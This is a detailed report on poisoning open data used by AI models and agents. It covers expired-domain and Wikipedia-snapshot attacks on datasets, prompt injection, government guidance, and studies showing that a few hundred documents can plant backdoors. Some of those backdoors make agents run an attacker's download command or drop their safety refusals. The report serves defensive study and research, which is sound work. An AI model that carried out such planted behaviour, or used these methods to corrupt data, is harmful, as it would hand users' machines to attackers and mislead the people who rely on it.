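# Protecting AI models, training data and agents against poisoned open data

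## How open data reaches AI models and agents, and where it can be corrupted

Data poisoning means planting or altering data so that a system that learns from it, or reads it, behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first examples to 2006, in programs that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, and 2008, in spam filters. Both kinds of security software learned from material that an attacker could send them.

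Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from material written by people the developer has never met. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) may need 11 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). No developer can commission or read that much text, so developers copy it from public websites. These sites are open data sources, meaning that outsiders can write to them and the AI's operator does not control them. Wikipedia is one example, and so is a public model hub, where anyone can upload trained models. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools, reading sources and taking actions, use the same sources while they work.

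### Two routes for one web page

One way a hobbyist's page on repotting houseplants can reach a model is through training. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies the page. The copy then goes through a curation pipeline (text extraction, filtering and duplicate removal). If it is kept, it joins the data for pretraining, the first, large training run on mostly web data. As the model learns to predict the next token, the page shifts its parameters very slightly, as do a vast number of other pages. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant or agent by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Post-training data can also be open. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may deliberately collect it from many people.

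On the reading route, the model is already trained. A user asks an agent why a fern is wilting. The model proposes an action such as a web search, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. This is a form of retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked to give the model evidence. The hobbyist's page is now in the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output, and the agent may order fertiliser based on that page. If the agent has a memory, meaning notes it saves for later sessions, it may also save a line from the page there. The next session then starts with the note but not the page it came from.

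An attacker who plants text for use in training has to wait for the next crawl and the next model, and cannot easily find out whether the pipeline kept the page. Text aimed at agents can take effect as soon as an agent opens the page. Poisoned training data reaches further, though, because a few large models support many applications, so a flaw in one model can turn up in products whose makers never saw the original data.

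| Where the data sits | Who can write there | How long a corruption lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Live web page | The site's owner, any editor of an open wiki, whoever buys a lapsed domain | Until someone corrects the page |
| Crawled copy or published dataset | The page's author up to the moment of the crawl, and afterwards whoever keeps the copy | As long as people use the copy, even after a correction to the live page |
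| Post-training data | Paid raters, volunteers, users who leave feedback | Once trained in, as long as in the model itself |
| Trained model | The developer directly, outsiders through the data | Until the developer retrains or repairs the model; models built on it may inherit the fault |
| Agent's context | Anyone whose page, e-mail or file the agent opens | Usually one task |
| Agent memory | The agent, from whatever it has read | Until someone deletes or corrects the note |

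The second row has an exception when publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, as some do, and each user downloads the pages afresh. Outsiders can still change the contents after publication, for instance by buying a domain on the list.

### What an attacker may want

Suppose a developer trains a gardening assistant on 100,000 documents, 50 of which were written by a prankster. Each of the 50 mentions an invented garden club and then recommends purple pots. The finished assistant gives ordinary advice, except that it recommends purple pots whenever a question mentions the club. A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, the text or circumstance that activates the behaviour. Here the trigger is the club's name.

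The poison rate is the poisoned share of the training data. In this case it is 50 in 100,000 documents, or 0.05%. The rate can differ when measured in tokens. If the planted documents are 200 tokens each and the average document in the whole set is 1,000, the rate is 0.01%. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. If the model brings up purple pots in response to 150 of 200 questions that mention the club, the attack success rate is 75%.

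That 75% means little without a comparison. The tester should also ask the questions without the club's name, and put both versions to an assistant trained on clean data, to check whether purple pots are simply popular. Vassilev and colleagues describe results from different studies in this field as routinely incomparable, because researchers start from different assumptions and use different methods. For example, the success rate of an attacker who knew the model's inner workings is a poor guide to how often an attacker who can only publish web pages would succeed.

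An attacker may have a simpler aim than a backdoor. A vandal might flood the web with garbled plant advice to make the assistant's answers worse for everybody. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues class this as an availability breakdown, which disrupts other people's access to a system's outputs or functions. A fertiliser seller might want the assistant to name a certain product as the cure for wilting. This attack needs no trigger, so the answer changes for everyone who asks about wilting. Vassilev and colleagues call it targeted poisoning and class it as an integrity violation, in which the system's output serves the attacker's objective.

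The taxonomy lists backdoors under integrity as well, but also under privacy compromise, the unauthorised access of restricted information. In its terms, they can also serve misuse enablement. In one cited line of research, poisoned human feedback trained a model to drop its safety restrictions whenever a certain phrase appeared.

How easily a developer would notice the poisoning depends on the attacker's aim. Ordinary quality tests should detect general damage. A change in the model's answers on one subject shows up only if someone asks about that subject and knows the right answer, and a backdoor shows up only if a test includes the trigger.

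A backdoor attack works only if somebody supplies the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues observe that, among attacks on predictive systems such as image classifiers, only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the data the system receives in use. With a chatbot, the attacker may have to type the trigger or wait for a user to do so. Agents make this easier, because an attacker can put the trigger on a page that an agent is likely to open.

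The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the type of system and the stage of its life. Two of the capabilities correspond to the two routes. Training data control lets an attacker insert or modify training samples, and resource control lets an attacker modify documents or web pages that a model takes in at run time. The owner of the houseplant page may exercise both with a single edit. The other capabilities are query access, which lets an attacker put questions to the model, and model control, which lets an attacker change its parameters.

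The March 2025 edition remains the latest final version. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agents and indexes them separately, so the categories for the reading route may change.

### Poisoning and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as part of its source material and wrongly treats as an instruction. If the houseplant page claims that ferns thrive on salt water and an agent repeats this, the page has poisoned the answer. The model correctly treated the text as evidence, but the text was false. It is prompt injection if the page instead contains a hidden line directing AI systems to recommend a particular shop and the agent does so.

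Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions in the same channel, with nothing to separate them. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They call the attack indirect prompt injection when a third party plants the instructions in a page or file. The victim is often the agent's own user. The planted text can make an agent give a wrong summary, hide a source or pass on private data.

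*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, attributes indirect prompt injection to "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to separate directives from content. It attributes backdoors and poisoning mainly to a different mechanism, which it also gives as the cause when an agent fails to maintain its context.

The difference matters for defence. To counter injection, a designer can train the model to rank its sources of instructions, or prevent the part of the system that reads web pages from taking actions. Vassilev and colleagues judge that such measures do not yet protect fully against every technique, and advise designers to assume that injection will sometimes succeed. Even a perfect defence against injection would not stop the agent from watering the fern with salt water, because that mistake comes from false information rather than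 an injected instruction.

Data poisoning and indirect prompt injection overlap in practice. The NIST glossary reserves "data poisoning" for training data, and the taxonomy classifies planting documents in a knowledge base (the collection a retrieval system draws from) as indirect prompt injection. Yet such a document can work by stating a falsehood, without containing any instruction, and researchers commonly call the attack knowledge-base poisoning. The two also overlap in an agent's memory. An injected instruction can make the agent save a false note, which remains after the task ends and serves as false evidence in later tasks.

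### Corruption without an attacker

Training data can also deteriorate without anyone intending it, because models now write a good deal of the text that crawlers collect. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of a language model trained on the previous one's output, rare content disappeared first and later generations drifted towards repetitive or senseless text. They called this decline model collapse. They tested a severe case, in which generated text replaced the human original; the decline was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, found that when generated text was added to the original data instead of replacing it, the error stayed below a fixed limit in their mathematical model, and their experiments with language models gave consistent results. The web looks more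 like this second case, since older human writing mostly stays online. However, Dohmatob and colleagues, in work presented in 2025, showed for a simplified statistical model that even a small constant share of generated data can stop larger training sets from bringing further improvement. It is unsettled whether this applies to frontier models, whose training data is heavily filtered. Developers who want to keep generated text apart must also be able to recognise it, and Vassilev and colleagues find that no watermark, a hidden statistical mark in a model's output, is reliable under all circumstances.

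### Unaltered, traceable and true

The most dependable checks on data are cryptographic. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. The publisher of a dataset posts the hash of each file, and anyone who downloads a file computes its hash again and compares the two. If a new owner of a lapsed domain has swapped the contents, the hashes differ and the downloader can discard the file. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this as a basic integrity check for training data from the web. The drawback is that a harmless correction to a live page changes the hash too.

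Hashes also fail to protect a file if an intruder takes over the publisher's website, because the intruder can replace the file and the posted hash together. A digital signature makes this harder. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. To pass off an altered file as genuine, the intruder would also have to steal the secret key. A signature doesn't show how carefully the publisher checked the file before signing it.

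Provenance is a record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. For the houseplant page, it might include the web address, the crawl date, the version of the extraction software and the filters the text passed. The record is mainly useful after a problem is discovered. If a site turns out to have published falsehoods, the developer can find every document that came from it and every model trained on those documents. Signing the entries makes later tampering detectable, but does not prevent or correct entries that were wrong from the start.

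Suppose somebody edits an encyclopedia article to give the wrong year for the first description of a fern, and an archive copies the article before anyone notices. The archive's hash matches, its signature is valid, and the edit history shows which account made the change and at what minute. The file is therefore unaltered and its origin is known, but the year is still wrong. Conversely, an anonymous page with no signature or history may well have the right year.

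A hash therefore gives a very strong guarantee against tampering after publication, but no protection against someone who publishes false data in the first place. Defences that try to judge the content itself address this more important problem, but without a comparable guarantee. Vassilev and colleagues describe many machine learning defences as empirical, adopted because they appear to work, and warn that finding poisoned samples in a large training corpus may be very difficult.

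Checking whether the year is right requires looking outside the file, at the botanist's original paper or at sources that reached the date independently. Provenance records can show whether sources are independent, which hashes and signatures alone cannot. For example, they can show that ten websites giving the same year all copied it from the encyclopedia, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

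## Attacks on published datasets through expired domains and Wikipedia edits

Before 2023, hundreds of papers on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set, and studied what would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption by looking for ways an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could change datasets already in use. They found that an attacker could do this through a lapsed web domain or a well-timed edit to Wikipedia.

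### Buying the domain behind an image

Publishers often release large image collections as lists of web addresses with captions. LAION-400M, from the German non-profit LAION, lists about 408 million images. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the images themselves, so each user downloads them with a program from the original sites, sometimes years later. Carlini and colleagues call their first attack split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different content at the same address.

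If a domain's owner stops paying for the registration, someone else can buy the domain and choose what every image URL under it returns. The buyer cannot change the dataset's captions, add URLs to its list, or affect anyone who has already downloaded the images.

To measure the exposure, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked these by images per dollar.

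The study's best-known figure is that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M. That is 40,800 of its 408 million images, at about 0.15 cents each. The price is low because the buyer pays per domain, and some domains host thousands of images. Five domains at $12 a year each would cost $60, and would reach the target if each hosted about 8,000 listed images. Further images cost more because an attacker would first buy the domains with the lowest price per image. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of the dataset, or 204,000 images, at roughly half a cent each. The prices come from a registrar's list of July 2023 and cover one year of control.

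The table gives the figures for five of the datasets. The last column multiplies the share by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | about 4,400 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
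| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 232,000 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total to buy. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some of the early ones were on domains that had since expired.

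An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check this, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests and answered each with a "not found" error. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. Even by this strict count, they found more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

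They also tested what such an attacker could achieve. On their own machines, they altered a copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images to text. For each of ten target labels, they found 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) whose captions already contained the label and replaced them with one unrelated picture. The model mislabelled that picture for six of the ten targets. In a second test of the same size, about nine in ten harmless pictures set off a filter for sexual content. These success rates are rough because they come from twenty targets in a single model. The tests also don't show what $60 would achieve, since the team chose domains by caption and allowed up to $1,000 for each set of ten targets.

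The team also looked for evidence that someone had already carried out this attack. In CC3M, for which they had the original files, they found one domain whose owner and images had both changed, but it belonged to a speculator who served advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found 183 million images, spread across 4.2 million domains, that had changed since the release. They checked only a few thousand of those domains and found nothing malicious, so they could have missed a discreet attacker.

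### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Volunteers revert much of the vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so an attacker rarely controls an article for long. But Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so developers train on the regular snapshots it offers instead. A false edit that is live when Wikipedia copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "frontrunning poisoning".

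The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia and estimated the exposure from public records. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant pace, so the researchers could use past snapshots to predict roughly when the next one would reach a given article. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. The records do not give exact copying times for past snapshots, which added up to 27 minutes of uncertainty on average. Over 18 months of edits, about 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

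The estimate combines the two:

share exposed = average over all articles of (1 if the edit comes before the copying, otherwise 0) × (1 − probability that someone reverts it before the copying)

The team knew only the range of times in which each article could have been copied, so they used whichever end of the range was worse for the attacker. An edit counted as late if it came after the earliest possible copying time, and volunteers had until the latest possible time to revert it. With the best lead time for the attacker, the team estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia could be poisoned.

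This figure assumes that the attacker edits every article once and meets no bans or speed limits, and the authors do not expect anyone to reach it. It is more useful as an estimate of the odds for a single edit. On these cautious assumptions, a well-timed edit had on average about a one in fifteen chance of entering the snapshot, and an attacker targeting one article could try again. The calculation leaves out false edits that nobody ever reverts, which need no timing.

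Smaller editions of Wikipedia were often easier targets because their snapshots finish sooner and run more predictably. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one. Estimated exposure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The risk from Wikipedia edits depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 language model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. They also object that earlier studies did not follow planted text through a curation pipeline, which might remove it. A small share can still pose a risk, because developers can repeat sources they trust during training, and there is evidence, covered in the next section,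 that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor whatever the size of the dataset.

### What the defences cost

A dataset's publisher can protect against swapped images by listing a cryptographic hash of each image for users to check. This completely stops an attacker who buys an expired domain, provided that the publisher computed the hash before the domain changed hands. LAION-400M may not meet that condition, because nobody saved the original files and the hashes can only come from a later download, by which time some domains may already have changed hands.

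Websites often resize images or save them in another format, and these harmless changes also fail the hash check. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M files from 2018 with a download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who enforced the check would keep a third of the dataset. Judging by the team's search for earlier attacks, almost none of the 1.8 million changed images were malicious.

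A perceptual hash, which fingerprints how a picture looks, tolerates small changes and would save most of this data. COYO-700M includes such hashes, but they give little protection against an attacker, who can craft a poisoned picture to match the original's hash.

The conference reviewers who accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new weakness. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first posted their findings. The reviewers have a point about the cryptography, but the CC3M figures help explain why publishers leave out a well-known check. LAION made its hashes for LAION-400M optional because, as the researchers put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

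For Wikipedia, the team proposed making false edits have to stay live longer to get into the dataset. One way is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. An edit that lasts 2.5 hours, the average time before a reversion, would then have only about a one in ten chance (2.5 ÷ 24) of being live when its article is copied. This assumes the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from other accounts.

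The other defense is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversions that trusted moderators make in that time. Half of all reversions come within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would cut the share of eventually reverted vandalism left in the snapshot from 50% to 10%. Neither defense helps much with articles that few volunteers watch, or with falsehoods that moderators believe.

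### Who adopted the defences

Six of the ten datasets added image hashes after the team's warning: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of its larger successor, LAION-5B. Two older collections of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had them. But of the six most popular download scripts for each of these two, only one checked the hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot flaw before the paper came out.

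The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. According to a copy of its manual, img2dataset computes a hash of every file by default, but comparing the hashes with a published list is a separate setting. A user who leaves that setting off has a record of the files received but isn't warned if one has been replaced. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded in April 2025 that the program's code had last changed in August 2024.

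LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in it. LAION (2024) then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which is still a list of links. According to Heise's news report *RE-LAION-5B*, the list includes a hash of each image file. LAION's *Questions, answered* notes that past releases still circulate through file-sharing networks that LAION does not control. Anyone who starts from a copy made before the warning may have no image hashes to check.

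People also still download from live links. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) documents a download of DataComp, another large image collection, with img2dataset in April 2026. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs, from its list of addresses. Many links were dead, so the software went down the list until it had 100,000 intact images. It checked for partial downloads and for error pages returned in place of images. These checks test whether a file is a complete image, so a complete image from a domain's new owner would pass them.

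New lists of links continue to appear, but some are less exposed to expired domains than others. LAION's *Open by default* describes a dataset with 1.3 billion addresses of videos on particular platforms, and the domain of a large video platform is unlikely to lapse.

### The 2025 guidance from NSA, CISA and their partners

In May 2025, both attacks entered government advice in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies consider both attacks straightforward to carry out and a viable threat to anyone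 who uses data on this scale. Their advice depends on how the data was published.

| Kind of dataset | Advice to publishers | Advice to data users |
|---|---|---|
| List of links, such as LAION-2B | Store a hash of every file; download the files again from time to time and remove or flag any that changed | Check each hash on download and discard files that fail |
| Snapshot, such as Wikipedia | Randomise the copying order, or freeze edits for review before release | Use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
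| General web crawl | None specific, as there is no trusted curator | Trust material that appears on many different sites |

Users should also digitally sign a dataset when they ingest it, keep it in a database that records every change, and abort training if that database fails its integrity check. The agencies want publishers to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset was clean when they released it, and they urge users to consider demanding such certificates.

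Most of the agencies' technical advice follows Carlini and colleagues' paper, including its weak points. The agencies repeat the 6.5% figure as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison, but omit the paper's caveat about bans and editing limits. Under their rule for hashes, a CC3M user would have lost two thirds of the images. That loss may be acceptable for a defence contractor with a narrow task, but a developer who wants as many images as possible has a strong reason to ignore the rule.

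The advice on web crawls is the weakest, because a crawl has no earlier, trusted version to compare with. A rule that accepts only material on which several sites agree is vulnerable to sites that copy one another, and it would also discard accurate material that appears on only one page. NSA and its partners accept that nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering data at this scale. They advise organisations without the resources to check web-crawled datasets to avoid them until some trust infrastructure exists.

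## How many poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor

The attacks on published datasets let an outsider control only a small share of the data. Whether that share is enough to change a model's behaviour depends on how much poisoned text a backdoor needs.

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data needed for a backdoor as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let their attacker write 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens their models trained on, or 100 million tokens. In a training set of a trillion tokens, the same percentage would be a billion tokens. If backdoors required a fixed percentage, the largest models would be the safest, because few attackers could publish that much text and get it collected.

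Larger models train on more data. A common rule, which researchers call "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that made it known, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, a model with 13 billion parameters (13B for short) needs 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens.

### 250 documents at every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training set grew. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations,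 they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran each setup three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only once a model has learned to follow instructions.

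They measured it with perplexity, which is low when a model finds each successive token of a text likely and high when it does not:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token

If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random tokens raise it into the hundreds. The team took 300 excerpts of ordinary text, let each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

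With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 600M model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13B model's 260 billion, so the attack worked on the larger model with a share about 22 times smaller. Poisoning 0.1% of the 13B model's data, the older benchmark, would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length.

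The smallest number of poisoned documents that worked in the team's tests was 250, but the true minimum may be lower. In Anthropic's published plots, perplexity in the 7B and 13B models starts to climb after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The attack with 250 documents was weaker in the 600M model, where perplexity rose by about 240, than in the larger models, where it rose by 400 or more. With 500 documents, the curves for the four model sizes nearly coincide.

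Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution by clean data. They also ran cheaper experiments on Pythia, an open 6.9B model with published copies from many points in its training. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. The team varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and again found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples. Poisoning the model early or late in its training made little difference, although it had seen four times as much clean data by the later point. The attack was less efficient when many poisoned examples were packed into the same training step. The team suspects this is because a model needs several successive updates to learn the behaviour.

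The finding applies to planting a specific behaviour. How much an attacker can degrade a model for everybody still depends on the percentage of the training data they poison. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law, C × ε^a, where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. A likely reason for the difference is that almost nothing in the clean data contradicts a rule about a rare trigger, whereas the rest of the training data counteracts general damage.

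### The number needed in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

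attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas could fit equally well, according to the paper, so the exact values matter less than how slowly the number grows with the dataset. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. Making it switch to German in over 80% of tests took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

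These numbers vary with the training settings and the planted behaviour. When the team changed the learning rate, which sets how far each example shifts the model's parameters, the number for GPT-3.5-turbo varied between 20 and 90. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4B agent to add a data-stealing action to its normal work. In 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. Again, the share of poisoned data did not predict the outcome. Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance, with success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed. By contrast, *PoisonForge* (2026), where the planted behaviour was a biased answer on particular tasks, reports an average success rate of 38.8% across twelve models after just ten poisoned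 examples, which made up 1% of the fine-tuning data.

Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned an 8B model on 600 questions about birds that all began with the same first name and had obsolete bird names as answers. The model then wrote like someone from the 19th century in about 8% of its answers to prompts containing that name. When they added 20,000 similar questions with other first names and modern bird names, the rate rose to 72%. They argue that the first dataset gave the model no way to tell whether the old-fashioned style belonged to the name or to questions about birds, and that the clean examples showed it belonged to the name. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect, and in a related experiment the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. A batch of data can therefore look harmless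 when tested alone and still plant a backdoor when mixed with other data.

### What further clean training does

After planting the German switch in Pythia, Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When they fine-tuned Llama with all the poison at the start, about 100,000 clean examples then brought the success rate close to zero.

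Training that targeted the planted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned their poisoned models on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. This test favours the defender, because the examples directly counter the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know what a backdoor does would have such examples only by luck, or because ordinary safety training already covers the behaviour.

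Zhang and colleagues' results fit this reading. They planted four behaviours during pretraining, at a poison rate of 0.1%, and then post-trained the models on clean data. Three behaviours survived, namely producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and favouring a certain product or false fact. The fourth, compliance with harmful requests, did not survive, and safety training directly opposes it. Gibberish survived even at a poison rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 72 models, so they did not establish that 250 documents would leave a backdoor in a finished chatbot.

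### From gibberish to commands

Another objection is that gibberish does little harm in a chatbot, because the user sees at once that something is wrong and the attacker gains almost nothing. Anthropic calls the behaviour low-stakes and leaves open whether more harmful behaviours follow the same pattern.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) answered the objection in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with agents that write and run commands on a user's computer. They trained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters from scratch, using Alibaba's Qwen3 design and 100 billion tokens of public web text. The attacker could add up to 0.1% of the pretraining tokens but could not influence anything afterwards. During post-training, which was clean, the models first imitated good answers and commands, then learned to prefer safe answers, and finally practised command-line tasks that were checked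 automatically.

The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. An agent that issues this command gives the attacker control of the user's machine, and the attacker can replace the program at any time without altering the model again.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other was any file path containing the name of a certain company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant anything once the model is in use.

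The researchers let the agent try each of about 1,000 test requests per trigger 32 times, and counted a request as a success if at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. The table gives this rate and the rate for single attempts after all post-training. Each figure is an average over three training runs at a poison rate of 0.1%.

| Model | Ordinary text: at least 1 of 32 | Ordinary text: single attempt | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 | Rare string: single attempt |
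|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the more generous measure because an agent in use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to break into any machine at a large company. If the attacker gets only one chance, the relevant figures are 50.9% and 1.8%.

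The rare-string figures also suggest that the backdoor worked on only a minority of requests, but repeatedly on those. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command, about 44% of requests would have produced it at least once in 32 tries (1 − 0.982^32), but only 10.5% did.

The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the requests also differed. With the ordinary-text trigger, users asked the agent to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a program is a natural step. With the rare string, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. The type of request may therefore explain some of the gap. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on either set of requests, which shows that the poison was responsible. But the researchers report no test of the same set-up requests with a neutral file path, so it is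 less certain that the company's name alone triggered the command.

A developer would have seen nothing unusual in ordinary tests. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models named the right command first in 67.2% of command-line tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the finished agents never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string requests.

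Success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so this comparison isolates the effect of size better than one in which the data grows too. The result also fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion that larger models need fewer examples. The evidence is thin because it covers only three sizes, and success in the three 1.7B runs with the ordinary-text trigger ranged from 24% to 84%. In fine-tuning, *PoisonForge* reports no consistent relationship between success and model size from 2B to 32B.

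### Why false statements worked better than imitation dialogues

Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents in two styles. The first, following Zhang and colleagues, imitated conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. The second was ordinary prose, such as a change log, forum answer or manual page, that stated the rule as a fact. A harmless equivalent would be a page claiming that a certain brand of printer always needs a restart after a paper jam.

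All the results in the table come from the prose. With imitation dialogues, the 4B agent's success rate over 32 attempts fell from 92.7% to 3.2% for ordinary text and from 10.5% to 0.0% for the rare string.

The researchers think the dialogues teach a habit of responding, which clean post-training replaces with better ones because it covers similar conversations. Prose would instead teach something closer to a belief. Post-training shows the agent how to issue commands but never contradicts the false rule, so the agent can still act on it. Not knowing the developer's chat format also handicaps an attacker who writes dialogues, but not one who writes prose.

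The measurements do not fully confirm this account. Success with the dialogues was already near zero after pretraining, before clean post-training could have overwritten the backdoor, though perhaps only because the model could not yet hold a conversation. With prose and the ordinary-text trigger, clean post-training strengthened the backdoor in the 4B model instead of removing it. Success averaged 30% after pretraining and rose to 92% after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learned the format of an agent. The two later stages barely changed it.

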